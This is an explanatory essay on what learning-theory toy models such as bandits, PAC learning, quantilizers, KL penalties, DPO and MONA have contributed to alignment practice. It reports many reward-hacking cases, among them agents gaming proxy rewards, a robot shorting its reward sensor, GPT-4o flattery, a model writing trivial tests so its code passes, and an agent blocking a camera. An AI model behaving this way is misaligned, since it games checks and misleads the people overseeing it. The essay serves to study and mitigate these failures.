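# What formal learning-theory toy models have contributed to AI alignment practice

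## Regret, bandits, PAC learning and what counts as a contribution

Learning theory is the branch of mathematics and computer science that studies what a learner can guarantee from limited data. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what their designers and users intend. Since about 2015, a fairly small group of researchers has worked on problems that belong to both fields. They reduce a safety problem, such as a system that games its own score, to a toy model, which is a deliberately simplified mathematical setting, and prove what a learner can or cannot achieve there. Over the same years, engineers built today's language models, mostly by experiment. How much the theorems had to do with that engineering varies a good deal from one theorem to the next.

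Most of these toy models are variations on three settings that are decades older than the safety work: bandits, online learning and PAC learning.

### Bandits and regret

A bandit is a learning problem in which one repeatedly picks an action and sees only that action's outcome. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes a gambler facing several slot machines that look identical but pay out differently. The original application was medical trials, where finding out which drug is worse means giving it to some patients. The book also gives the example of a news site that shows each visitor one of several headlines for a story and records whether the visitor clicks. The site never finds out whether that visitor would have clicked on a different headline.

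Suppose that readers click headline A 5% of the time and headline B 3% of the time, and that the site does not know this. Each showing of B then costs 0.02 clicks on average. Regret is the sum of such costs: how much worse a learner did than a stated comparison policy, which here is the policy of always showing the best headline. Over T rounds,

Regret(T) = T × b − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)

where b is the average reward of the best action and r₁, r₂ and so on are the average rewards of the actions the learner actually picked. A site that alternates the headlines forever has a regret of 5,000 × 0.02 = 100 clicks after 10,000 visitors, and the figure keeps growing in proportion to the audience. A site that shows each headline 1,000 times and then sticks with the better performer loses 20 clicks during the trial and most likely nothing afterwards. There is about a 1% chance that the trial misleads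 it, and then it loses another 160 clicks on the remaining 8,000 visitors.

A longer trial wastes more rounds on the bad action but makes a wrong commitment less likely. Slivkins shows that the best balance is a trial of roughly T^(2/3) rounds, which keeps regret to about T^(2/3), ignoring a logarithmic factor. Algorithms that drop an action as soon as the data show it to be worse reduce regret to about √T. So do optimistic algorithms, which treat every action as if it were as good as the evidence still allows. They often pick an action because there is little data on it, which is harmless when the actions are headlines.

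Regret of √T or T^(2/3) is sublinear, meaning that regret divided by T goes to zero as T grows. With √T, a million rounds produce a regret of about 1,000, or 0.001 per round. The guarantee covers only this average. A total of 1,000 could come from a thousand rounds that each went as badly as possible, and the bound does not restrict when they happen. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that training a model continually while it is in use also gives only an average-case bound and that "single errors could still occur".

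Average performance seems like the right thing to measure under two assumptions, but both fail for the irreparable mistakes that real environments contain. In Slivkins's basic bandit model, every reward lies between 0 and 1, so the learner can lose at most one unit of reward in a round. Each round also starts afresh, so the learner can always play the next one.

### Online learning, where the data may be hostile

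Online learning takes place over a sequence of rounds, and every mistake along the way counts. In the standard version, the learner sees the full result of each round, but the theory assumes nothing about where the data come from, so an adversary may be choosing them. Bandits are a version in which the learner gets very little feedback.

Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, begins with a guessing game. In each round, an adversary secretly picks a number between 0 and 1 and the learner guesses it. The learner's loss is the squared difference, and its regret is its total loss minus the total loss from guessing the best single number in hindsight every round. Orabona proves that the simple strategy of guessing the average of all previous numbers has regret of at most 4 + 4 ln T after T rounds, whatever the adversary does. This bound is about 32 after 1,000 rounds and about 59 after a million,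 or 0.00006 per round. The proof relies on the average of t numbers changing very little when one more is added. Round t therefore adds at most 4/t to the regret, and these fractions sum to roughly a logarithm.

Low regret guarantees little about any particular round. Suppose the adversary plays 0 for 999,999 rounds and then plays 1. The learner's last guess is 0, which is as wrong as a guess can be. Its total loss is 1.25 (0.25 from an opening guess of one half, and 1 from the final round). The comparison policy, which is the best fixed number in hindsight (one millionth), has a total loss of almost exactly 1. Regret is therefore about 0.25, and the final round adds almost nothing to it because the comparison policy also loses almost 1 in that round.

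So regret is always relative. Low regret against a poor comparison policy is compatible with terrible results, and for safety purposes much of a theorem's meaning lies in what its author chose to compare with. (The emotional overtones of the word are an accident. Orabona traces the idea to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951, who disliked the name because it seemed to him "charged with emotion".)

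### PAC learning and realizability

In PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the learner studies a batch of samples and is then tested on new samples from the same source. The aim is that, with high probability, its error on the new samples is small. Valiant introduced the idea in *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), using the example of an urn that holds a huge number of marbles of S different types in unknown proportions. The task is to find out which types the urn contains. Some types may be too rare to find reliably, but Valiant proved that 2h(S + ln h) draws are enough to find types that make up all but a fraction 1/h of the urn, with a probability above 1 − 1/h. With ten types and h = 100, about 2,900 draws give a better than 99% chance of covering 99% of the marbles, with no guarantee about which types are in the remaining 1%.

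The same reasoning works for prediction. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) uses the example of someone who has tasted some papayas and wants to predict from colour and softness whether the next one will be tasty. Suppose the learner starts with 1,000 candidate rules and discards any that misjudges a papaya already tasted. A rule that is wrong about more than 1% of papayas survives m tastings with probability at most 0.99^m. After 1,152 tastings, the chance that any such rule remains is below 1%, so any rule left is probably approximately correct.

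That argument needs at least one rule to survive, so it assumes realizability, which means that the truth is one of the hypotheses the learner considers, here one of the 1,000 rules. If taste depends on the soil the tree grew in, every rule may eventually fail, and the guarantee no longer holds. A weaker version, agnostic PAC learning, drops the assumption and guarantees only that the learner will do nearly as well as the best rule on the list, however bad that rule is. Realizability fails in practice for any learner whose world is more complicated than its hypotheses, yet many of the safety theorems depend on it.

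PAC bounds are attractive because, as *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch* (Sutherland, 2025) notes, the standard ones hold for any distribution of data and depend only on the set of hypotheses, the measure of error and the number of samples. But they require the training and test data to come from the same source. The lecture notes *Theoretical Machine Learning* list two further limitations of the basic model, besides realizability: it works offline, and it assumes that nobody picks the samples to fool the learner. Chatbots whose users search for prompts that break them routinely violate this last assumption.

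### How developers train a language model

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual method for training one. The model first learns by imitation, predicting the next token across an enormous body of text and then across a much smaller set of questions with good answers, so that it answers a question instead of writing more questions. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, each answer gets a score, and the training algorithm makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from a reward model, a second network trained on human judgements of which of two answers is better. In mathematics and programming, it may come from an automatic check of whether the answer is right. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose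 training method ChatGPT followed, OpenAI used about 10,000 examples to teach the model to imitate good answers, 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Developers now run many more stages and use a growing share of their computation for reinforcement learning.

In its simplest form, this last stage is a bandit problem, and Lambert notes that researchers sometimes call it one. The prompt is the situation, the whole answer is a single action, and the model gets a score only for the answer it gave. This match is part of why theorems about bandits might be relevant to language models, but it is far from perfect. The number of possible answers is enormous, the learner starts out knowing a great deal, and a model that works as an agent over many steps changes the situation it will face next.

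A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation, and a language model is one. The base policy is the trusted or imitative policy that an optimizer starts from or is kept close to, usually the model at the end of the imitation stage. The score is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for the true reward, which is what the designers want. Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward in ways that do not increase the true reward, or that reduce it. Lambert's examples include answers that are long and confident but no more helpful, and the repetition of rare tokens that a reward model scored highly. An April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o so flattering that it congratulated a user who claimed to be a god. Reward hacking is different from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. A reward-hacking model also scores well on new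 examples, but by a faulty proxy.

To describe how far training has moved a model from its base policy, researchers use KL divergence, a measure, in nats, of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Imagine a prompt with only two possible answers, flattery and honest criticism. The base policy Q flatters 10% of the time. After training, the new policy P flatters 50% of the time. For two outcomes the formula is

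KL(P, Q) = P(flatter) × ln[P(flatter)/Q(flatter)] + P(criticize) × ln[P(criticize)/Q(criticize)]

which gives 0.5 × ln 5 + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) = 0.80 − 0.29 = 0.51 nats. A model that always flatters has moved ln 10, or 2.3 nats. Had the base policy flattered only once in a thousand times, always flattering would be 6.9 nats away, and had it never flattered, the divergence would be infinite. The order of the two policies matters as well: swapping them turns 0.51 into 0.37. And the measure is blind to quality. If criticism had been the 10% answer and training had raised it to 50%, the divergence would again be 0.51 nats, although the model would have improved.

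### Why anyone builds a toy model

These settings omit a lot. The basic bandit has a handful of actions, reward distributions that never change, and rounds that do not affect each other. Much of online learning theory requires convex (bowl-shaped) loss functions, which neural networks do not have. AISI describes a "significant gap" between typical training setups and the theory of them, and its open questions include basic ones such as why some batch sizes and learning rates work better than others. In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, Foster and Rakhlin (2023) leave out the main training methods of deep reinforcement learning. They also leave out learners that start from a powerful pre-trained model, as every current language model does. They expect exploration to remain important for such systems, though perhaps in a very different form from the one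 theorists have studied.

The basic settings leave things out deliberately, though. Foster and Rakhlin describe them as idealized problems that each capture one or two difficulties. A bandit problem isolates the difficulty of seeing only the outcomes of one's own choices, so any failure there comes from that difficulty. In a real training run, many things happen at once, and it can be hard to tell which of them caused a failure.

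Proofs also cover cases that tests miss. Orabona argues that testing an algorithm on some datasets is not enough, because a fixed dataset is not an adversary. For example, Adam, one of the most widely used algorithms for training neural networks, had no correct proof, so its users did not realize that it fails on particular sequences of losses until other researchers exhibited such sequences in 2018. It is typical of deep learning both that theory exposed this flaw and that engineers mostly kept using Adam anyway, since the networks they cared about trained well.

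Formal models can also produce impossibility results. Valiant compared the study of learning to the theory of computation, where mathematicians needed a precise model of mechanical calculation before they could show that some things are not computable. His own paper gives a limit on learning that no amount of experiment would have established. If secure ciphers exist, then some functions that are easy to compute cannot be learned efficiently from examples, even if the learner can choose which examples to see.

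### Five grades of contribution

None of this shows whether a given theorem changed what engineers do. Enthusiasts and sceptics of theory often mean different things by "contributed to practice", and the scale below separates the possible meanings.

| Grade | What happened | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Adoption | Practitioners took the method from the theory | The theory came first, the method in use is recognizably the one in the theorem, and the system's builders cite the theory or say that they drew on it |
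| 2. Independent discovery | Practitioners reached the same method by another route | The method in use is older than the theorem, or its authors give a different origin for it |
| 3. Explanation or prediction | The theory accounts for why a practice works, or predicted how it would fail | An experiment on a real system that could have contradicted the theory; for a prediction, also a date before the failure |
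| 4. Vocabulary | Empirical researchers took over a problem statement or a term | Later experiments that pose the problem in the theory's form and cite it |
| 5. No trace | Only other theorists used the result | A search of citing papers and developers' documentation that finds nothing else |

Bandit theory produced SquareCB, an algorithm that has clearly been adopted in practice, though outside safety. It is designed for bandits in which the learner sees some information about the situation before it acts. SquareCB predicts the reward of every action and usually picks the action with the highest prediction. It gives each other action a probability that shrinks as its predicted reward falls further below the highest. This rule came out of an attempt to prove a regret bound, and few people would have guessed it otherwise. Foster and Rakhlin report that SquareCB ships in Vowpal Wabbit, the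 software behind Microsoft's Azure Personalizer, and in Meta's Pearl library, and that Uber, Adyen and Expedia have documented uses of the algorithm or its probability rule. They invented SquareCB, so they are not neutral, but anyone can check the software, which includes it by name. A safety theorem would need evidence of use about as good as this to earn grade 1.

It is hard to tell whether engineers adopted a method from theory or discovered it independently. Someone may have added a citation as a courtesy after the method already worked. A missing citation also proves little, because people in this field talk to each other and can use an idea from a blog post in a training run without citing it. Dates settle some cases, because a method that was in use before a theorem existed cannot have come from it. In other cases, the best evidence is usually what the engineers wrote at the time about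 where the idea came from.

Grade 3 is the easiest to award too generously. Almost any theorem about optimization will seem to explain some observation about language models after the fact, and a sufficiently flexible story explains the opposite observation equally well. For example, theory correctly identified sequences of losses on which the Adam optimizer fails, but that alone did not show that Adam fails when training real networks, and for the most part it did not fail there. A theorem earns grade 3 when somebody has tested its consequence on a system that the theorem does not literally describe, and the consequence held.

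One result can earn more than one grade. For example, engineers may find a method on their own and later learn from a theorem when it fails. The grades measure uptake, not merit, so a correct and important theorem can stay at grade 5 for years. Grade 5 is also the most provisional. Lambert points out that the developers of the most complex models no longer publish full details of their training, so a large company could be using a method daily without any public record of it.

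## Quantilizers: limiting how hard a system optimizes

A system that searches hard enough for the highest proxy reward tends to choose an action that the proxy scores wrongly. One remedy is to search less hard. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety, defined this idea formally and proved a theorem about it in 2015, then presented the work at a workshop the following year. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, uses the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market. Its proxy reward is profit, which doesn't account for whether it causes a crash. Its designers could add a penalty for crashes, but they would also have to think of every other possible harm.

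Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, needs a base policy and a number q between 0 and 1. The base policy might be the probabilities with which a human trader would choose each possible strategy. The quantilizer ranks these strategies by proxy reward, here profit, keeps the best ones that together make up a fraction q of the human's choices, and picks one at random in proportion to the human's probabilities. With q = 0.1, it samples from the most profitable tenth of the human's choices. With q = 1, it imitates the human exactly, and as q shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximizer that always takes the most profitable strategy the human might choose.

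### The bound on hidden costs

Call the base policy's probability of taking an action D(a), and the quantilizer's Q(a). The quantilizer either drops an action or keeps it, and because the actions it keeps had a total probability of only q, it has to divide their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. So for every action,

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

and no action becomes more than 1/q times likelier than before. Now let c(a) be the hidden cost of an action, meaning any harm that the proxy leaves out, and let k be the average hidden cost of the base policy. If hidden costs are never negative, then

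Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ Σ D(a) × c(a)/q = k/q

Suppose that one in every thousand strategies the human trader picks would crash the market, and count a crash as a cost of 1, so that k = 0.001. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 0.01. It reaches that limit if all the crash-causing strategies are profitable enough to fall in the top tenth, where they make up 1% of the choices instead of 0.1%. A maximizer would be certain to crash the market if the most profitable strategy were one of them.

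Designers don't have to know which strategies cause crashes, or even that crashes are the danger. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, describes this as the main appeal of quantilizing: designers can specify a safe class of actions without trusting any individual action in it.

Choosing q is difficult, though. In the trading example, the worst-case chance of a crash is 1% at q = 0.1, 10% at q = 0.01 and 100% at q = 0.001. Profit, the proxy that the operator can see, keeps rising as q falls, so an operator who sets q by watching profit will set it too low. *Embedded Agency* describes q as a knob that "will seemingly improve performance" until the system fails, possibly without warning.

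### The optimality theorem

Many cautious policies have some bound on harm. Suppose the designers require the expected hidden cost to stay within 1/q times the base policy's, whatever the hidden cost turns out to be. Taylor also proved that, under certain conditions, the quantilizer has the highest expected proxy reward of any policy that meets this requirement.

The proof has two steps. If a policy takes some action more than 1/q times as often as the base policy does, then a hidden cost that falls on that action alone breaks the limit. Every acceptable policy therefore obeys the same cap on each action as the quantilizer. Under those caps, the way to collect the most proxy reward is to raise the highest-scoring action to its cap, then the next highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which is exactly what a quantilizer does. (Two methods in everyday use are close relatives: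 the KL penalty, which charges a model for its KL divergence from the base policy, and best-of-N, which draws N answers, keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, and so roughly matches a quantilizer with q = 1/N.)

The theorem assumes that the designers know nothing about the hidden cost except its average under the base policy. If they knew, for example, that only very large trades can crash the market, they could forbid those trades and maximize profit over the rest. The theorem also assumes that the proxy may overestimate how good an action is but never underestimates it.

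Even when both conditions hold, the guarantee is useful only if the base policy is safe enough. With k = 0.2 instead of 0.001, the bound at q = 0.1 is 2, which is useless if the worst possible cost is 1. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value. *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted distribution would come from. Measuring k is also hard, because confirming that a policy causes a disaster less than once in a thousand times takes thousands of trials, and any of them might cause one.

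Repeated decisions are a further weakness, which MIRI lists among the problems Taylor identified. If a system with q = 0.1 quantilizes each decision separately, each choice can become 10 times as likely as under the base policy. A particular pair of choices can then become 100 times as likely, and a sequence of ten can become ten billion times as likely. If the harm comes from the combination, as when individually harmless trades add up to market manipulation, the bound soon becomes useless. Quantilizing over whole plans keeps the factor at 10, but the system then has to rank whole plans and needs a base policy that produces them. The problem matters for language models, which choose hundreds of tokens in a single answer.

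Another old worry is that a system that settles for "good enough" might build a maximizer, since a maximizer would certainly deliver a good-enough result. MIRI answers that building a maximizer is an action like any other, so if the base policy does it once in a million times, a 0.1-quantilizer does it at most once in 100,000. This seems right, but *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no reason to keep quantilizing when it modifies itself or builds other agents.

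### When the proxy undervalues good actions

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, drops the condition that the proxy errs only by overestimating. Carey writes the true reward as the proxy reward plus a hidden part, which can be positive or negative, and assumes that human demonstrations lose, on average, at most k on the hidden part.

If the proxy can undervalue an action by at most c, quantilizing still has the best guarantee, but a worse one. The quantilizer's expected loss on the hidden part can now be as large as

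k/q + c × (1 − q)/q

With k = 0.001, q = 0.1 and c = 0, this is 0.01, as before. With c = 0.1 it is 0.91. For example, nine in ten of the human's actions might have a hidden benefit of 0.1, and the remaining tenth a hidden harm of 0.91. The average is 0.09 − 0.091 = −0.001, so the demonstrations look almost harmless. If the harmful tenth also has the highest proxy reward, the quantilizer picks only those actions, which removes the benefits that had been offsetting the harms. A shop that ranks its staff by sales could get this result, since the ranking gives them no credit for talking a customer out of a bad purchase.

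If the proxy can undervalue or overvalue an action without limit, every policy except pure imitation can do arbitrarily badly, including every quantilizer with q below 1. If the hidden part can be arbitrarily good but never worse than −c, the best guarantee comes either from maximizing the proxy, which loses at most c, or from imitating, which loses at most k. Quantilizing is then a poor compromise between the two. The theorem therefore favours quantilizers only when the proxy can greatly overvalue actions but not greatly undervalue them. Whether a real task meets this condition is an empirical question that is usually hard to settle.

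Carey also tested quantilizers on three small tasks. In each, the quantilizer was a neural network trained to imitate only the demonstrations with the highest proxy reward. Carey compared it with a network that imitated all the demonstrations and with an optimizer, a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy.

| Task | Human demonstrations | Proxy reward | True reward | What the optimizer learned |
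|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car (a car in a valley between two hills) | 901 | How far right the car is | Reaching the finish quickly | To stay on the right-hand hill and never finish |
| Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Distance covered plus time before the run ends | To lean forward and fall over |
| Video Pinball (an Atari game) | 380 | The game's score | The score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | To trap the ball there |

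The optimizers gamed the proxy in all three tasks, and the quantilizers got more true reward than the optimizers in each. But the quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, with q = 0.01. Larger values of q made little difference there, and in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

Video Pinball was the only one of the three tasks that met the theorem's conditions, because the hidden part of its reward was purely a penalty, but quantilizing helped little there. It worked best in Hopper, where the theorem gave no guarantee. This was probably because people who made the robot lean forward also tended to hop well, so the 38 or so demonstrations with the most lean were good ones. In Video Pinball, the same q leaves about four games to learn from, which may partly explain the small benefit.

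The results are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees a minimum level of performance but not an improvement over imitation. They do not confirm the theorem, and mainly support the intuition behind it, that a proxy can be a decent guide within the range of normal human behaviour and a terrible one outside it. Even that support is modest, because the tasks were small and each method had only five training runs.

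Carey mentions that researchers working on planning arrived at quantilization independently of Taylor in 2017. Their system evaluated plans in a learned model of the world, where the plan with the best predicted result often exploits an error in the model. They had the same problem as Taylor, except that the prediction was faulty rather than the reward.

### Quantilizing when the reward signal is corrupt

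Taylor's and Carey's versions both start from a trusted policy. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) considered an agent that has no demonstrations, only a reward signal that is sometimes wrong. The agent moves among a finite number of states, each with a true reward between 0 and 1 and an observed reward. In corrupt states, the two differ. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading.

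The first result is that, without further assumptions, no agent can do well in every world. For any world, there is a mirror-image world in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the sensor errors change so that the agent observes the same thing in both. Whatever the agent does, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 per step, so doing well in one means doing badly in the other, and it cannot tell which one it is in. The robot may suspect that the shower reading is false, but its observations fit equally well with a world where the shower reading is true and the reward for baking cakes is false.

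Everitt and colleagues therefore made the problem much easier by assuming that at most m of the n states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high-reward states are common. At least half of the states have a true reward of 0.5 or more, at least a tenth have 0.9 or more, and so on. An agent that maximizes observed reward can still have an average regret close to 1 per step, which is nearly the worst possible. An agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about the true reward can do just as badly. It has no way to find out which states are corrupt, so it settles on whichever state looks best given its prior beliefs, and that state may be corrupt.

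A quantilizing agent does much better under these assumptions. It visits every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward is at least some threshold t, and stays there. At least (1 − t) × n states pass the threshold and at most m of them are corrupt, so the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most m/((1 − t) × n). Otherwise the agent earns at least t per step. The best threshold is 1 − √(m/n), which gives

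average regret ≤ 1 − (1 − √(m/n))²

If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the threshold is about 0.97, the chance of landing on the corrupt state is at most about 3%, and the average regret is at most about 0.06.

The benefit comes entirely from good states outnumbering corrupt ones. In a small experiment, Everitt and colleagues placed agents on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and between one and four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9. With four goal tiles, Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, earned an average true reward of 0.01 because it spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilizer with a threshold of 0.8 earned 0.77, but with only one goal tile it earned 0.05. The quantilizer's results also varied a lot between runs, because an agent that picks the corrupt tile stays on it.

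A quantilizer has to randomize over the states it ends up in, rather than over its actions. A variant of Q-learning that chooses actions at random, with a preference for high-scoring ones, earned only 0.11 with four goal tiles. If many actions lead to the corrupt state, most random choices of action end up there.

This becomes difficult when an agent cannot earn reward by standing still. The general version of the algorithm has to estimate the value of every fixed policy in the environment, and Everitt and colleagues call it "unsuitable for practical implementation". A year later, Vanessa Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extended Taylor's version to multi-step problems and gave a polynomial-time algorithm, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. But the algorithm is for problems with a finite set of states, and a language model has far too many possible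 conversations to list.

Everitt and colleagues preferred, where possible, to let the agent learn about a state from somewhere else. For example, the robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is a good idea. If enough independent sources report on each state, and few enough of them are corrupt, the agent can work out the true reward by majority vote. They recommended quantilizing when such cross-checking is impossible.

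### The price in capability

The 1/q cap on how much a quantilizer can multiply an action's probability applies to brilliant actions as well as disastrous ones. If a human would hit on a strategy once in ten thousand tries, a 0.1-quantilizer has at most a one in a thousand chance of choosing it, however good it is. A quantilizer built on human behaviour therefore acts roughly like a human on a very good day. Companies that want systems to make discoveries no human would make are unlikely to accept that limit.

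How much reward a quantilizer gives up depends on the task. In one boat-racing game, an agent learned to circle endlessly and hit the same targets instead of finishing. Everitt and colleagues point out that circling scored only about 20% more than winning the race, and they estimate that a quantilizer could give up about that much score and choose among many winning strategies. But if an agent can seize control of its own reward signal, cheating may earn vastly more than honest work, and a quantilizer would have to give up nearly all of the observed reward to avoid cheating.

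*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's long account of its safety plans, argues against quantilizers in its discussion of "limited optimization". Shah, Irpan and colleagues argue that quantilizing restricts all of an agent's planning and execution, which significantly reduces performance, and they do not expect the benefit to justify the loss. They cite no experiment for this, but the argument follows fairly directly from the cap. Their view also carries some weight because three of the five people who wrote the 2017 paper on corrupt rewards, Everitt, Krakovna and Shane Legg, co-wrote the 2025 paper.

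So quantilizers have not reached grade 1. *Quantilization*, a reference page on LessWrong, where Taylor, Kosoy and Carey all posted their ideas, calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than "a practical buildable design". Grade 4 fits best, more because of the term than the problem statement. Everitt and colleagues, like Carey, took the method and its name from Taylor but tested it on problems they had formalized in their own ways. Google DeepMind still uses the term for a design option it rejects.

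Shah and colleagues are more hopeful about a related idea, limiting how far ahead a system optimizes instead of how hard. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call their version "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (MONA). Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if it leads to high rewards later. MONA uses only the immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be, made before its results are known. An agent can still learn to make long-term plans, but only plans that make sense to the overseer.

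In one experiment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, so almost any code would pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA-trained model had a lower measured reward but wrote better code. MONA gave the model no incentive to make the tests easy, because the later reward for passing them did not affect how it learned to write tests.

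This restriction is much more selective than a quantilizer's. It removes the incentive for reward hacking that takes several steps to set up, but leaves the agent free to optimize each step as hard as it can. It therefore does not prevent single-step reward hacking, such as flattering the user, and the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step. If the overseer's approval depends on actual outcomes, multi-step reward hacking can return.

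MONA also keeps the agent from learning strategies that work for reasons the overseer cannot follow, such as the 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled expert players and turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for later systems with strongly superhuman abilities. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose potential for harm they considered limited.

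Shah and colleagues single out MONA as the notable exception among methods for limiting optimization, most of which nobody had tested in frontier AI systems. Four of them also worked on MONA, so they are not neutral. MONA's language-model experiments also had only two steps each. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) returned to the longest of the original tasks, a grid in which an agent can block the camera that measures its work and so collect its reward twice. When a learned model supplied the approval, agents trained only briefly avoided the hack but did too little of the work. It remains open whether training them for about a million steps, as in the original experiment, would restore their performance or bring the reward hacking back.

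## The KL penalty in language-model training

Quantilizers have remained theoretical, but the KL penalty, a closely related method, became standard in training language models on human preferences. It limits optimization less strictly than a quantilizer does, because training can make any answer more likely, even a very rare one, as long as the extra reward outweighs the added penalty.

### The best policy under a penalty

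In the bandit version of preference training, the base policy gives a whole answer y with probability π₀(y), and the reward model scores it r(y). Training looks for the policy π that maximizes

average reward under π − β × KL(π, π₀)

where β is the price of one nat. In a training run, the software samples answers and subtracts β × ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] from the reward of each. An answer that the model now gives ten times as often as the base policy therefore loses 2.3β.

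Lambert derives the best policy in a few lines. Written out, the objective is

Σ π(y) × (r(y) − β ln[π(y)/π₀(y)]) = −β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The expression π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not add up to 1. Dividing it by its total, Z, gives a proper policy:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

In terms of π*, the objective is β ln Z − β × KL(π, π*). Training does not affect the first term, and the KL divergence is zero when the two policies are the same and positive otherwise. So π* is the best policy.

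If the base policy again flatters 10% of the time and the reward model scores flattery one point higher than honest criticism, the best policy with β = 1 flatters 23% of the time. This rises to 45% with β = 0.5 and 99.96% with β = 0.1.

Unlike a quantilizer, the best policy under a KL penalty keeps every answer and multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. If all rewards lie within a range of 1, no answer can become more than exp(1/β) times as likely, but that cap is about 22,000 when β = 0.1. There is no cap if rewards have no upper limit.

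### Direct Preference Optimization

The formula for π* also led to a training method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which dates from 2023. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the reasoning. Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(y) = β ln[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β ln Z

This looks useless at first, because computing Z means summing over every possible answer. But people's choices depend only on differences in reward, at least in the Bradley-Terry model, the usual statistical model of comparisons. In that model, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The two copies of β ln Z cancel, which leaves

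P(A preferred to B) = σ(β ln[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β ln[π(B)/π₀(B)])

Everything on the right side of the formula is easy to compute. DPO adjusts the language model until the formula fits the recorded choices as well as possible. It needs no separate reward model, and the language model does not have to generate new answers during training.

If people prefer A to B 73% of the time, the difference in reward is 1. With β = 0.1, a perfectly fitted model's odds of giving A rather than B are 22,000 times the base policy's. A fairly mild preference becomes a near certainty, as it would in reinforcement learning with the same β.

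The formula constrains only the relative likelihood of the two answers, so training can make both less likely as long as the rejected one's likelihood falls faster. Lambert describes a common fix, which adds a term to keep the preferred answer's own likelihood high.

DPO is a very clear case of grade 1, adoption, because the method is a theoretical formula solved for a different variable. But the formula comes from control theory, not from AI safety research.

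### Where the penalty came from

The KL penalty came to language models from work on music generation. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note. Its melodies lacked direction, and 63% of its notes were in passages that repeated one note too often. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the network for following rules of composition and penalize it for departing from what it had learned from the songs. Excessive repetition almost disappeared, and listeners preferred the new melodies. A version trained only to follow the rules lost so much of what it had learned from the songs that, under the original network, its notes were little more likely than random ones.

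Jaques and colleagues wanted to preserve what the network had learned from data and to keep its output varied. They also distrusted hand-written rewards, and their experiment with drug-like molecules showed why. The network could exploit the reward by writing the one-letter molecule "N" over and over, so they had to patch the reward by hand. They took the penalty from KL control, a branch of control theory that they trace back to papers from 2007.

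Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI brought the method to large pre-trained language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters on people's choices among four continuations of a text. They credit Jaques and colleagues for the penalty, which they say keeps the output varied, keeps the model within the range where the reward model is valid, and keeps the text coherent and on topic, since the labellers were judging only style. Without the penalty, a model trained to write positive text produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

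Neither paper cites Taylor or any other work on quantilizers, and KL control is older than Taylor's theorem. The penalty therefore belongs in grade 2, independent discovery. Engineers used it partly because their models wrote gibberish without it, but the second purpose that Ziegler and colleagues give is essentially the argument for quantilizers, that a proxy is reliable only near the behaviour it was built on. Their team included safety researchers, such as Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who may have known about quantilizers, but nothing in the paper suggests that the idea came from there.

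An accident during the same project showed that the penalty can keep text fluent without stopping the model from learning the wrong behaviour. A bug reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced gibberish. But the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so training rewarded bad text while still favouring natural language. The labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write it fluently, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

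### How much a KL limit allows

Suppose that the base policy takes some disastrous action once in a million times. Raising its probability to 50% costs

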